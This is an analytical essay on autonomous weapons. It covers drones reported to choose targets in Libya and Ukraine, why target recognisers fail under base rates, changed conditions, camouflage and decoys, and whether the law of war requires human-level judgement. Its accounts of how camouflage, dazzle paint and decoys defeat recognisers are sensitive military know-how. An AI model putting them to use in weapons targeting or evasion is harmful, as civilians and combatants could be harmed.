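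Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) likewise notes that the panel did not say for certain that such weapons had killed anyone. STM, the drone's manufacturer, denied that it could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. STM has reasons to deny it, but the panel published little in that paragraph to contradict the denial. Whether a person chose the Kargu-2's targets in Libya is unknown, and none of these accounts names the drone's processor.

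The panel also listed a Harpy among the weapons that reached the Tripoli government's side that spring. If anyone launched it, that would be a clearer case of a machine choosing its own target, because a Harpy can only work that way.

### Russia's V2U

The V2U is a Russian propeller drone with a warhead of up to 3 kg. Ukraine's military intelligence service says it can "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence", as quoted in Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist, wrote that the drone was making 30 to 50 flights a day across three areas of the front in May 2025, in posts cited by Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*.

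More is known about its computer than about the Kargu-2's. People who examined wrecks found a Jetson Orin on a Chinese carrier board. It reportedly runs YOLOv5, a free, widely used program for detecting objects in images. CSIS says the drone recognises vehicles, infrastructure and human activity by contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification". This is hard to reconcile with YOLOv5, which normally labels each object it detects by class. Either the Russian engineers changed the program considerably or the description is loose. The difference matters because a drone that attacks "trucks" and one that attacks "things that move" pose very different risks to civilians.

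CSIS describes an incident in May 2025 in which seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, formed a circle and then attacked together. It treats this as evidence that the group selected the target autonomously. But V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July still contained mobile-network modems, and United24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, reported that operators could take manual control through a Ukrainian SIM card. A person could therefore have redirected the drones in May. V2Us may also recognise each other by markings on their wings, but CSIS says this is inferred from pictures and behaviour.

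In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, argued that drones of this general type still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target, and that they generally needed some communication. That was a reasonable reading of the hardware at the time. But the wrecks from October and November 2025 had no modem or other external communication system, so nobody could have chosen a target for those drones after launch.

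A person might still have chosen the target before launch. A drone without a radio can fly to a building at programmed coordinates, as cruise missiles have done for decades, without selecting a target itself. The missing modem is evidence of target selection only when combined with the recognition software or with attacks on vehicles that had moved since launch. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system, and that level of confidence seems about right. A human probably did not choose the late-2025 version's individual targets, at least when they were mobile.

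### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian investigators believe that an operator had programmed it to fly to the station, and that the drone itself chose the exact object to hit on its final approach. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) adds that Russia had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a building near the station and exploded there without reaching a tank.

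The evidence is better than for Libya, though Ukrainians handled nearly all of it. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Drones from these attacks carried cameras and Jetson Orin computers but had no antennas for an operator. Ukrainian experts said that the computer was unencrypted, so they could view the stored terrain images and read code that listed the kinds of object to attack. That code would be the most important evidence because it bears directly on target selection, but the public has only the experts' word for it. New York Times reporters photographed the computers in two other wrecks, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. Meduza notes that the wreck of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the newspaper's article.

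Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, called this the first documented case in which a Russian drone with an autonomous system killed civilians. CSIS had earlier written about "civilian casualties" from the V2U, but that term can include the wounded.

The headline of Ruberry (2026), *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, calls the drone "fully autonomous", as does Meduza's. The scheme of Wood and colleagues would place it in a more modest category, weapons that make the final selection within limits set by people. A person chose the petrol station and software chose the tank. The drone is harder to classify under the Pentagon's definition, because who selected the target depends on whether the target was the station or the tank.

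In the mass-produced version of the Molniya drone, a person picks the target and the software follows it. With a different computer and a trained network, the same type of drone apparently picks the target too. Ukraine says that Russia has been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, says Ukraine is doing similar tests in Crimea. Nobody has reported deaths from the Crimea tests.

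| Weapon | Did a person choose the individual target? | Known computing hardware | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, automatic mode | No | Radar and fire-control computer | Decades of service |
| Harpy | No | Radar receiver and stored signal library | Well-documented design |
| VGI-9 and The Fourth Law's module | Yes | Small onboard computers, processors unnamed | Interviews with makers and users |
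| Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 | Unknown | Unknown | A paragraph by the UN panel, which the maker disputes |
| V2U, late 2025 | Probably not, if the target was mobile | Jetson Orin | Ukrainian examination of wrecks |
| Molniya, Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | The petrol station yes, the tank probably not | Jetson Orin | Ukrainian examination, partly seen by reporters |

### Choosing a target and choosing it well

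The Harpy shows that a weapon can choose its own target without general intelligence, even if every Ukrainian claim about the V2U and the Molniya is wrong. The newer drones appear to extend this ability from targets that give off a distinctive signal to ordinary objects that only a camera can identify. They appear to do it with a computer that costs a few hundred dollars and, in the V2U's case, free software.

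Almost nobody has published the data needed to judge how well these weapons choose targets. Those data would include what share of the objects a drone attacked were the kind its makers intended, what share were lawful targets, and how many civilian objects it correctly left alone. At the rate Beskrestnov reported, V2Us would have made between 900 and 1,500 flights in a month, but none of these accounts includes a tally of what they hit. Phalanx and the Harpy have long records, but people gave each of them a task that depends mostly on a simple measurement. Success at such a task is weak evidence that a camera drone would choose well in a city.

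In the Zaporizhzhia attack, the error was in the drone's flying, so the attack is not clear evidence of poor target selection either. The recognition software may have found the right tank, or it may not have had the chance. A person had sent the drone to a petrol station in a city, and with perfect recognition and steering it would have blown up a propane tank there.

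## Where does target recognition fail, and would general intelligence help?

A recogniser that does very well in tests can still be wrong about half of what it flags in the field. Its accuracy may drop because an enemy disguises its vehicles, or because the ground and viewing angle differ from those in the tests. But even if the recogniser works exactly as well as it did in testing, half its alarms can be false, because the share of correct alarms also depends on how many non-targets are in the area.

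### The same recogniser in a desert and a city

Suppose a recogniser flags 95 percent of the military vehicles it sees and wrongly flags 1 percent of other vehicles. It searches a stretch of open desert with 20 vehicles, then a city with 1,000. Ten of the vehicles in each place are military.

| | Desert | City |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 10 | 10 |
| Other vehicles | 10 | 990 |
| Correct alarms, on average | 9.5 | 9.5 |
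| False alarms, on average | 0.1 | 9.9 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 99% | 49% |

An alarm multiplies the odds that a vehicle is military by 95, which is the 95 percent detection rate divided by the 1 percent false-alarm rate. In the desert, the odds start at 1 to 1 and rise to 95 to 1. In the city, they start at 1 to 99 and rise only to 95 to 99, so a weapon that attacked everything it flagged there would hit more civilian vehicles than military ones.

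Finding more of the military vehicles would barely help. Even if the recogniser found all ten, only about half the vehicles it flagged in the city would be military. To be right as often as it is in the desert, it would have to cut its false alarms from 1 in 100 civilian vehicles to about 1 in 10,000. Looking twice would cut them nearly as much if the mistakes in the two looks were independent, but they usually are not. A delivery van that resembles an army truck in one frame of video will probably resemble it in the next. A different type of sensor, such as a heat camera, is more likely to reveal the mistake.

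A soldier with the same error rates would have the same problem. Soldiers can compensate by demanding better evidence before they fire in a city. Engineers can likewise raise the recogniser's minimum score, though it will then miss more military vehicles. This does not require general intelligence, but it does require a fair estimate of how many civilian vehicles are around. That estimate can go out of date quickly, for example if a road that was empty at noon fills with refugees by evening.

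### Changed conditions

The example assumes that the error rates are the same in both places. Recent measurements suggest that they can change a great deal.

For more than 25 years, engineers have tested radar recognisers on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten types of military vehicle. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a modern neural network on it and got 99.1 percent of the test images right. Shaya then blanked out the vehicle in every image, trained the network again, and still got 73.3 percent, where guessing would get 10. The training and test images share the same ground clutter, so the ground around a vehicle helps the network identify its type. Researchers have known about this since 2004. The test also doesn't show how often a network would mistake a bus for one of the ten types, because it only measures how well the network tells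 those types apart.

A newer dataset, *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), has 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. Shaya trained a network on two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil. It identified 96.8 percent of vehicles correctly in other images from those scenes, but only 22.8 percent in factory, urban and woodland scenes. When Shaya blanked out the background in training and testing, accuracy on the new scenes rose to 30.8 percent. The background had therefore caused some of the errors, but removing it recovered only 8 of the 74 lost points. These figures overstate the danger in one respect, because a weapon that confused two models of van would not necessarily attack either.

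Recognition also gets worse when the viewing angle changes. Shaya trained networks on radar images taken at some downward angles and tested them at others. Accuracy averaged 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees, and 26 percent at 45. Adding training images from the test angle for only some vehicle types made the network worse at recognizing the rest. With a 45-degree gap, it identified 22.4 percent of vehicles correctly when it had no images of any type from the test angle. When it had such images for most types, its accuracy on the remaining few fell to 9.0 percent, and it mistook most of them for types it had seen at that angle. A weapon trained on good images of tanks and poor images of buses might similarly mistake a bus for a tank. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists other factors that alter a vehicle's radar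 image, including its configuration, its material and anything that partly hides it.

Camera recognisers have similar trouble. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of freely available detectors on new military footage from France and Norway, some of it with snow, rain or trees in the way. The detectors only had to find people and vehicles, not identify their type. The best scored 29.3 out of 100 on average precision, which rewards finding objects and penalises false alarms and badly placed boxes. On small objects seen from the air, none scored above 10 on a stricter version of the measure.

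YOLOv5, the program that Russia's V2U drone reportedly runs, scored 23.6 overall and 15.4 from the air. These scores don't measure the V2U's own performance, since Russian engineers have presumably trained their copy on military images. Detectors also sometimes lost points for leaving a tank's gun barrel out of the box they drew around it, which would not matter in combat. Liezenga and colleagues still conclude that training on military images is crucial.

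Bad weather does not always have such a large effect. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) reports that an older detector scored between 79 and 94 out of 100 on an ordinary vehicle across five light and weather conditions.

A recogniser may identify a captured vehicle correctly and still pick the wrong target. Both armies in Ukraine use the T-72 tank, and both have put captured vehicles into service, so the label "T-72" would be correct for either side's tank. Paint and markings may help to tell them apart. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy, cited in Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI*, explained that recognisers associate markings and colours, as well as shape, with each type of target. A crew that drove a captured tank home before repainting it could therefore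 be targeted by its own side.

### Deliberate deception

Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, measured how camouflage affects a detector. They trained it on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. It scored 86.6 out of 100 on similar photographs and 56.8 on photographs of vehicles under branches, netting or multispectral covers, which also hide a vehicle from infrared sensors. Most of the camouflaged vehicles were still clearly visible, but the detector mainly had trouble telling similar types apart when camouflage hid their distinguishing features.

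Stein and colleagues then used Qwen, a general image-editing model, to add artificial camouflage to the detector's training photographs. This raised the score on real camouflage to 69.9, recovering a little under half of the loss, and did not harm performance on uncamouflaged vehicles. Even pasting plain black bars over the photographs raised it to 62.6. Qwen did less well with the multispectral covers because it did not reproduce them accurately. After the researchers tuned Qwen on 14 pairs of specialist examples, the detector's score on those covers rose from 70.9 to as much as 79.8.

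In 2026, Russian forces began painting trucks with vivid stripes. In June, Chapple's *Zebra Trucks* reported that the pattern could hide them from Ukrainian drones that use AI. A person would still easily recognise a striped truck, and would probably notice it sooner than a plain one. Todd Humphreys, quoted in Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), said the paint makes trucks look unlike the images the recogniser trained on. Engineers could retrain it on thousands of images of striped trucks, but the Russians could then change the paint. The evidence that the stripes work is expert opinion rather than a count of trucks that escaped. In July, Radionavigation Lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) noted that remote human operators still flew the drones, which would limit the paint's benefit.

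Such tricks also worked in an older American experiment, which the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), as summarised in Task and Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was developing a system to detect people approaching a squad. Marines walked around in front of it for six days to provide training data. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach and touch the robot undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two moved forward under a cardboard box, giggling, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him. The system had learned to detect people walking, and none of the Marines looked like a person walking. Scharre warned that the result did not reflect what AI could do by 2023.

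Armies also build decoys. According to Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025), decoy tanks in Ukraine range from canvas-covered wooden frames to inflatables that imitate a tank's heat and radar signature. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point argues that a decoy only has to be good enough against weapons that recognise threats automatically. Decoys can also deceive people. Forces News' *From bouncy castles to the battlefield* describes a strike video publicised by Russia in which a drone homes in on a decoy Ukrainian rocket launcher.

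### Cummings's scale

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare* (Cummings, 2017), a paper for the London institute Chatham House, offers a way to judge which of these tasks a machine can handle. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, extended a scale of human reasoning by the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen and arranged its levels by how much uncertainty each has to cope with. The last column of the table applies her scale to targeting.

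| Level | What it involves | Cummings's example | A targeting task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-based | Practised, rapid adjustment to feedback | Keeping an aircraft steady | Steering a drone towards a truck it is tracking |
| Rule-based | Following a stored procedure | Looking up what to do after a fire warning | Comparing a radar signal with a library |
| Knowledge-based | Imagining how events might unfold when no rule quite fits | Ditching an airliner in the Hudson River in 2009 | Working out why a man is digging beside a road |
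| Expert | Fast judgement and intuition under the greatest uncertainty | Releasing a weapon | Deciding in seconds whether to fire when the picture is unclear and people are moving nearby |

Skill-based tasks are the easiest to automate because engineers can express the feedback in equations. Rule-based tasks are also good candidates. In 2017 Cummings thought knowledge-based and expert reasoning were still "beyond the realm of computers". A drone could hit a fixed target on a military base, as many countries' missiles already did, but no drone could tell from live video that it had found a particular person and that its weapon would kill nobody else.

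How much reasoning a task requires can depend on its surroundings. Cummings gives the example of navigation, which is fairly easy for a drone in open sky and much harder for a driverless car in traffic. In target recognition, "attack any tank" may be a workable rule in an empty desert, but in a city with decoys, captured tanks and wrecks, someone has to work out when the rule applies.

General-purpose models have since crossed the upper boundary that Cummings drew, at least in some fields. They write programs from loosely worded requests and solve mathematical problems without being given a procedure, which is knowledge-based reasoning by her description. It is less clear whether they could do this reliably in a few seconds, using sensor data that an enemy is trying to corrupt. People can also test a model's code or check its proof before relying on it, whereas a shot cannot be undone if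 the model turns out to be wrong.

Cummings's own objection has moved from ability towards reliability. *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (Cummings, 2025) argues that authorities should ban generative AI, which produces text or images, from controlling or guiding any weapon until researchers can model and predict its hallucinations, the false outputs it presents as fact. This standard is reasonable but would be hard to apply only to generative AI. The radar network that fell from 96.8 to 22.8 percent was a narrow system, and its high test score did not predict the drop.

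### Three kinds of failure

Whether a more intelligent machine would help depends on why the recogniser failed. One way to find out is to give an expert the same sensor data and plenty of time. If the expert can identify the object by its appearance, better narrow training should help. If the expert can identify it only by using other knowledge about the situation, the machine needs wider reasoning. If the expert cannot identify it, greater intelligence will not solve the problem.

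The gains from the artificial camouflage suggest that camouflage is mostly a problem of narrow training. Retraining should deal with striped trucks too, but someone has to notice each new disguise, collect or create images of it, and update the drones.

A recogniser with broader knowledge might need fewer of these repairs, since it could identify the wheels and cab under the stripes, or recognise that cardboard boxes don't normally move. The evidence is mixed. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) cites earlier studies in which CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, handled some changes in conditions better than conventionally trained recognisers but performed much worse when researchers altered images specifically to cause errors. In Shaya's tests, a model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images relied on the background even more than a network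 pretrained on ordinary photographs did. Both models are far from general intelligence, so these results do not rule out that a much more capable model would do better.

Other failures come from misreading the situation. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI weapon that patrols a border, mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. The weapon may have identified the gunfire correctly but misjudged what it meant. To avoid that mistake, it might need to consider where the bullets landed, what the other side's guards usually do and whether its own patrol had strayed across the border. Engineers could train a narrow system to distinguish shots aimed wide from shots aimed at the patrol. That system might still be wrong about a hunter or a wedding party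 firing into the air, and nobody could list every such case in advance.

General intelligence would help most here, provided the machine had the relevant information. A drone without a radio link has only its sensors and whatever people loaded before launch. If the guards agreed to a ceasefire an hour after the drone took off, that information would not reach it.

The third kind of failure occurs when the data do not contain the information needed to identify the target. In November 2024, the Associated Press's *Operation False Target* reported that Russia was launching both armed drones and unarmed decoys at Ukraine, with some of the decoys stuffed with rags or foam. One factory was making about 40 decoys and 10 armed drones a day. The two looked the same on radar, which gave Ukrainian crews only speed, direction and altitude. One sharpshooter said, "We only find out after it's shot down."

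In the terms of the desert example, a radar return that is equally likely from a decoy and an armed drone multiplies the odds by 1. An observer who already knew that more than half of the drones were decoys would learn nothing more from the return. A more intelligent observer might find a clue that the crews had missed, such as a habit of placing decoys at the back of the group, but no observer could find one if both kinds of drone produced the same data.

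More data may help where more intelligence would not. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine and Russia increasingly using advanced tank decoys* describes a Ukrainian drone that flew towards what looked like a group of T-72 tanks. Up close, their rounded corners and lack of detail showed that they were inflatable. Similarly, if a patrol has reported that the drain beside the man with the shovel flooded the road that morning, a machine able to connect the report with the picture could make a much better guess about him.

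If there is no more information, the decision depends on how much harm each mistake could do. Ukraine's air defences try to stop every drone, because an armed one that gets through could destroy a block of flats, while shooting at a decoy mostly wastes ammunition. Shooting the man with the shovel could kill a farmer, and the convoy may be able to wait or take another road instead.

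## Does the law of war demand judgement that narrow systems lack?

The strongest argument that autonomous targeting needs human-level intelligence comes from the law of war. Whether a soldier may lawfully attack someone can depend on what that person intends, and a camera cannot detect intentions. *Losing Humanity* (2012), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School, gives the example of two children playing with toy guns near a soldier, while their mother runs after them and shouts at them to stop. The soldier could recognise that the mother is afraid and the children are playing, and would hold fire. An autonomous weapon might detect only two armed people and a third running towards it, and attack.

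Human Rights Watch thought such cases would matter a great deal, because insurgents often wear no uniform and armed forces have to identify them by their conduct. To tell a fighter from a civilian, a soldier often has to work out what the person intends. One way is to understand the person's emotional state, which Human Rights Watch believed only someone with emotions could do. It quoted the philosopher Marcello Guarini and the computer scientist Paul Bello, who wrote that a system without emotion could not predict what others will feel or do "based on its own states". Human Rights Watch concluded that no technical fix could give a weapon this ability.

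The weakest step in the argument is the inference that a machine without emotions cannot understand them. Guarini and Bello rule out only one method of predicting people, which is to consult one's own feelings. A doctor can recognise a kind of pain she has never felt because she has learned how patients describe it and how they behave. A machine might similarly learn what frightened parents do, though researchers would have to test whether it could predict their behaviour reliably in a war.

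A weapon could also spare the family without understanding them if engineers programmed it never to fire on anyone who had not fired first. Some attackers would get closer as a result, but the weapon has no life to lose. The law allows this caution because, as Shany and Shereshevsky note in *Programmed to Obey* (2025), it permits force against legitimate targets but does not require it. A machine can therefore avoid many unlawful attacks by holding fire whenever an attack's lawfulness is in doubt. An army might find such a weapon nearly useless because it would pass up too many lawful targets, so the judgement a weapon needs depends partly on how many of those targets its commander wants it to attack.

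### Strong AI as a remedy

Human Rights Watch considered whether a more intelligent machine would solve the problem. John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, had advocated robotic weapons with "strong AI", arguing that they might make war less destructive. By "strong AI" he meant machines with "the general human capacity for abstract thought and problem solving", which is close to what people now call AGI.

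Human Rights Watch rejected strong AI as a remedy, partly because scientists disagreed about whether or when anyone could build it. It argued that robotics would almost certainly advance faster than AI, so armies would probably field autonomous weapons before the industry knew whether strong AI was possible. It added that even a machine that could think like a human would lack emotion, compassion and the ability to understand people.

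The doubt about feasibility has weakened the most, since general-purpose models can now solve many hard problems without being given a procedure. The worry about timing has held up better, since Russia's V2U drone reportedly chooses targets with a small object detector, and its makers did not wait for anything like strong AI.

The last reason means that Human Rights Watch was not saying AGI would be enough, because it treated reasoning and understanding people as separate abilities. But a machine with human-level knowledge and reasoning in every domain would, by definition, be able to work out what people intend about as well as people can, even though it might feel nothing. If understanding others does not depend on feeling what they feel, AGI would answer the objection that machines misread people, but not the objection that they kill without compassion.

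### Distinction

Under the rule of distinction, armed forces may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Winter (2020), in *The Compatibility of Autonomous Weapons with the Principle of Distinction*, argues that applying the rule requires observation, recognition and judgement. If a drone is watching a man beside a road, observation means picking out his figure from the background. Recognition means identifying him as a man with a shovel. Judgement means using knowledge of the situation to decide whether he is a fighter laying a mine or a civilian clearing a drain.

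Winter thought that machines might already surpass humans at observation and recognition but that their capacity for judgement was still far more limited. He concluded that using autonomous weapons based on the technology of the time would be unlawful. His first claim now seems to overstate machines' abilities, because recognisers can perform very badly in unfamiliar surroundings. Winter's references include work on AI that screens for breast cancer or finds weeds in fields, but military targets, unlike tumours and weeds, can be disguised. His conclusion also seems too broad for a weapon like the Harpy, because people make the difficult judgements before launch.

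*Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, a briefing paper for the UN talks, gives a more general reason for doubt. It argues that military rules, unlike the rules in an algorithm, always have to be interpreted in a specific situation. That is true of the rule "attack only military objectives", but some situations leave much less to interpret than others.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) distinguishes objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, military radars and warships, from those that become military objectives only because of their location, purpose or use. The second group includes a hotel while troops are staying in it and a civilian vehicle while it is taking soldiers to the front. A weapon triggered by the signature of an enemy submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship, but one that targets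 utility trucks used by soldiers could easily attack similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians. The ICRC would therefore limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) replies that critics define autonomous weapons too broadly, misunderstand the principle of distinction, and ignore how armed forces develop and use these weapons. The reply is good when people control the weapon's surroundings. If a commander sends a weapon only into waters where every vessel is a warship, the weapon can comply with distinction without being able to recognise a civilian. The reply is much weaker for a weapon that searches for people to attack in a town.

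People are harder to classify because their legal status can change in seconds. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian stealing weapons from a military base. If he plans to sell them for his own profit, he keeps his protection from attack. If he is taking them to help the enemy, he is directly participating in hostilities and loses that protection for as long as he does so. The two thefts could look identical on video, and general intelligence would not help much if the video were the only evidence. But the law already requires an attacker in doubt to presume that he is a civilian, and a narrow system could follow that presumption.

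Surrender is more difficult, because an enemy soldier in uniform is normally a lawful target until he does something that protects him. There is no single agreed way to surrender, and some states interpret a white flag as surrender while others, including the United States, interpret it as a wish to negotiate. A soldier putting down his rifle to raise his hands may look to a sensor like one about to aim it. Wounded soldiers are also protected, and they may lie still, gesture incoherently or crawl towards the enemy for help. Human Rights Watch describes a robot sentry that has shot an intruder once and has to decide whether to shoot again. The intruder might be badly wounded, slightly wounded, faking an injury or just knocked over by the blast.

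If the sentry held fire in every unclear case, it would not shoot a wounded man. But enemies would soon learn which postures made it stop, and could use them to get past it. To be both lawful and useful, the sentry would have to tell real surrender from pretence, in forms nobody had listed in advance, while enemies tried to fool it. This is the strongest argument for broad judgement in the rule of distinction. It does not quite prove that AGI is necessary, since interpreting soldiers' behaviour is only one skill, but no narrow system described so far comes close to having that skill.

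The law also forbids denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC argues that weapons unable to recognise surrender or incapacity could violate this rule, especially in swarms, where several might strike soldiers already out of the fight. In an August working paper, the ICRC (2026) repeated its concern about wounded, sick and surrendering fighters.

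### Proportionality

Part of applying proportionality, the rule against excessive civilian harm, is arithmetic, which a machine can do. Suppose a commander wants to destroy a mortar beside a house, and the blast would kill anyone inside. There is a 30 percent chance that 10 civilians are in the house, and otherwise it is empty. The expected number of civilian deaths is 0.3 × 10, or 3.

The calculation cannot show whether 3 expected deaths are excessive. Someone might decide that destroying an idle mortar justifies no more than 1 expected death, but that destroying one shelling a crowded hospital justifies up to 5. The same strike would then be unlawful in the first case and lawful in the second. Software can easily compare 3 with either limit, but no sensor can measure the limits themselves, because they express how much a person thinks the military gain is worth. A commander might also reasonably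 feel differently about three certain deaths and a 30 percent chance of ten, though both have an expected value of 3.

A narrow weapon could apply limits that people set before launch, but the right limit changes. The ICRC notes that the advantage gained from destroying identical objects can vary as the wider military situation develops. Human Rights Watch gives the example of an aircraft that finds an enemy leader in a city. The leader's importance might depend on the moment in the war, while cars come and go and a school bus might drive into view.

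Estimating the harm can also require wide knowledge. Commanders have to count reasonably foreseeable indirect harm, and the ICRC says there is no fixed limit on how distant or delayed it can be. Hitting a power line might kill nobody on the spot but stop the pumps that supply a hospital with water. A system trained to count people in images would miss that harm. People could give it a map of critical sites, but the map would not cover everything a town depends on, or how that had changed since the last attack. So estimating harm, though it looks more mechanical, may need general intelligence more than deciding what is excessive does.

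The law of war allows reasonable commanders to disagree about when expected casualties are excessive, so a machine would only need to stay within the range of their answers. The Red Cross commentary that Human Rights Watch quotes allows commanders a "fairly broad margin of judgment", and an international tribunal asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected excessive casualties. Human Rights Watch takes these standards as evidence that the law calls for human psychology. Testing whether a machine stays within the range would be difficult, though, because the disputed cases would have no agreed answers to check against.

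Aurel Sari identifies three ways to handle proportionality once a weapon has chosen its target. The weapon could send its sensor data to a person, who would make the assessment, but this takes time and requires a communications link. The weapon could make the assessment itself, but Sari reports near-universal agreement that current AI is not good enough. Or engineers could program it to break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians. The last option is the least technically demanding, but it severely limits the weapon's usefulness. It may be possible to find places without civilians, but places without civilian objects, such as fences, wells or parked cars, are harder to find.

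### Precautions

Commanders must also do everything feasible to verify that a target is lawful, choose weapons and methods that reduce harm to civilians, and warn civilians if circumstances allow. They must call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not lawful or that the attack would do excessive harm. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, given both military and humanitarian considerations.

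Some of this is easy to automate. A Harpy breaks off its attack if the radar stops transmitting before impact. A drone with a camera could do the same if a large vehicle entered the blast area. But the Harpy aborts because it has lost the radar's signal, and it could not detect that the radar crew were trying to surrender.

The phrase "becomes apparent" is hard to turn into a rule because almost anything could make a mistake apparent. People might hang sheets from their windows, or a supposed military convoy might turn out to be a funeral. Nobody could list every such sign before launch, and the ICRC says instructions given before an attack are not enough on their own. A weapon could hold fire whenever it detected something unfamiliar, but it would rarely attack unless it could identify which unfamiliar things mattered.

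The duty to choose suitable weapons applies to the decision whether to use an autonomous weapon. The ICRC argues that the law may require a commander to choose another weapon if using it is feasible and it would let a person intervene before the strike. If so, an autonomous weapon's speed would not justify leaving nobody able to stop it.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed to build legal rules into the weapon itself. As Human Rights Watch describes it, his "ethical governor" would check each attack in two steps before the weapon could fire:

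1. **Constraints.** The governor asks yes-or-no questions based on the law of war and the rules of engagement, such as whether the target is a combatant. A single violation blocks the attack. If there is none, the attack can still go ahead only if the weapon's orders require it.
2. **Proportionality.** The governor assigns numbers to factors such as the chance of a militarily effective strike and the possible damage to civilians and their property. An algorithm combines these with what the sensors detect. The weapon may fire only if the attack satisfies every constraint and keeps civilian harm to a minimum in relation to the military necessity of the target.

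The governor does not require general intelligence if its inputs are correct. For the mortar, it could use the 30 percent chance, the 10 people and a limit that officers had set to block or allow the strike. For the frightened mother, it would first need to establish whether she was a combatant, which it could not do itself. If its recogniser wrongly classified her as one, even a perfectly programmed governor could approve an unlawful attack. Arkin's design therefore deals well with the risk that a machine might ignore the rules when its facts are correct, but the critics mostly worry that its facts will be wrong.

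Arkin acknowledged that it was too early to say whether effective compliance was feasible. He still expected autonomous weapons to follow the law better than humans could, because they could process more information faster and would not act out of fear, anger or a desire to save themselves. Even a simple machine has the last of these advantages. A robot at a checkpoint can wait another two seconds in a situation where a frightened soldier may shoot because waiting could get him killed.

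### The real soldier as the standard

Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, objects that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, thinks rationally and is immune to negative emotions. Real soldiers are biased, tired, frightened and sometimes angry, and decades of psychological research show how much this distorts decisions, particularly in dangerous and uncertain situations. Heller also claims that the law of war depends on human understanding "far less" than critics assume. He thinks autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law better than human soldiers ever have.

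The claim about understanding is convincing for radars and warships, whose legal status rarely depends on anyone's state of mind, but less so for the robot sentry and the man with the shovel. Evidence that soldiers make bad decisions also does not show that machines would decide well. To show that, researchers would have to give soldiers and machines the same situations and count the mistakes each made, including failures to attack lawful targets.

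Comparing machines with real soldiers sets a standard lower than AGI in one respect, because a weapon would only have to match soldiers at the job it took over. A machine that misjudged fewer people at checkpoints than soldiers did could meet that standard even if it couldn't write a letter or plan a campaign.

In other ways the bar may be higher than a real soldier's performance. The law does not excuse an unreasonable attack just because many soldiers would have made the same mistake, so a machine that copied a biased soldier's errors would copy his violations too. Also, if one soldier misunderstands a gesture, the soldier beside him may not, but a thousand copies of the same program could all misunderstand it the same way.

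The duty to take precautions also raises the standard a machine must meet. Suppose 1,000 civilians approach a set of checkpoints. Soldiers working alone would wrongly fire on 10 of them, a machine working alone on 5, and soldiers who can see the machine's warnings on 2. The machine makes half as many errors as the soldiers, but using it alone would still kill or injure three more civilians than having soldiers work with it. If there is time for a person to look, and no strong military reason not to, the law favours using them together. To justify removing the person on grounds of civilian protection, a machine would have to do at least as well at that one task as people who have its help, which means doing better than people without it.

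A lack of time can reverse this. When a rocket is about to land on a base, a soldier may have no time to consider a warning, and a machine that is merely good could be the best protection available. Under the human comparison, a system therefore needs narrow competence rather than a single level of intelligence. That competence may have to exceed human performance, by a margin that depends on what people could feasibly contribute.

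### Which parts of verification can a machine do?

Sari examines one precaution in detail, the duty to verify targets under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. He divides the duty into four elements and considers who would perform each one with the Harpy and with a hypothetical, more autonomous version of the SPICE-250 guided bomb.

| Element | What it involves | Harpy | Freer SPICE-250 |
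|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Finding out what the possible target is and what is happening around it | Partly the weapon, by sensing radar signals | Partly the weapon, by searching with its camera |
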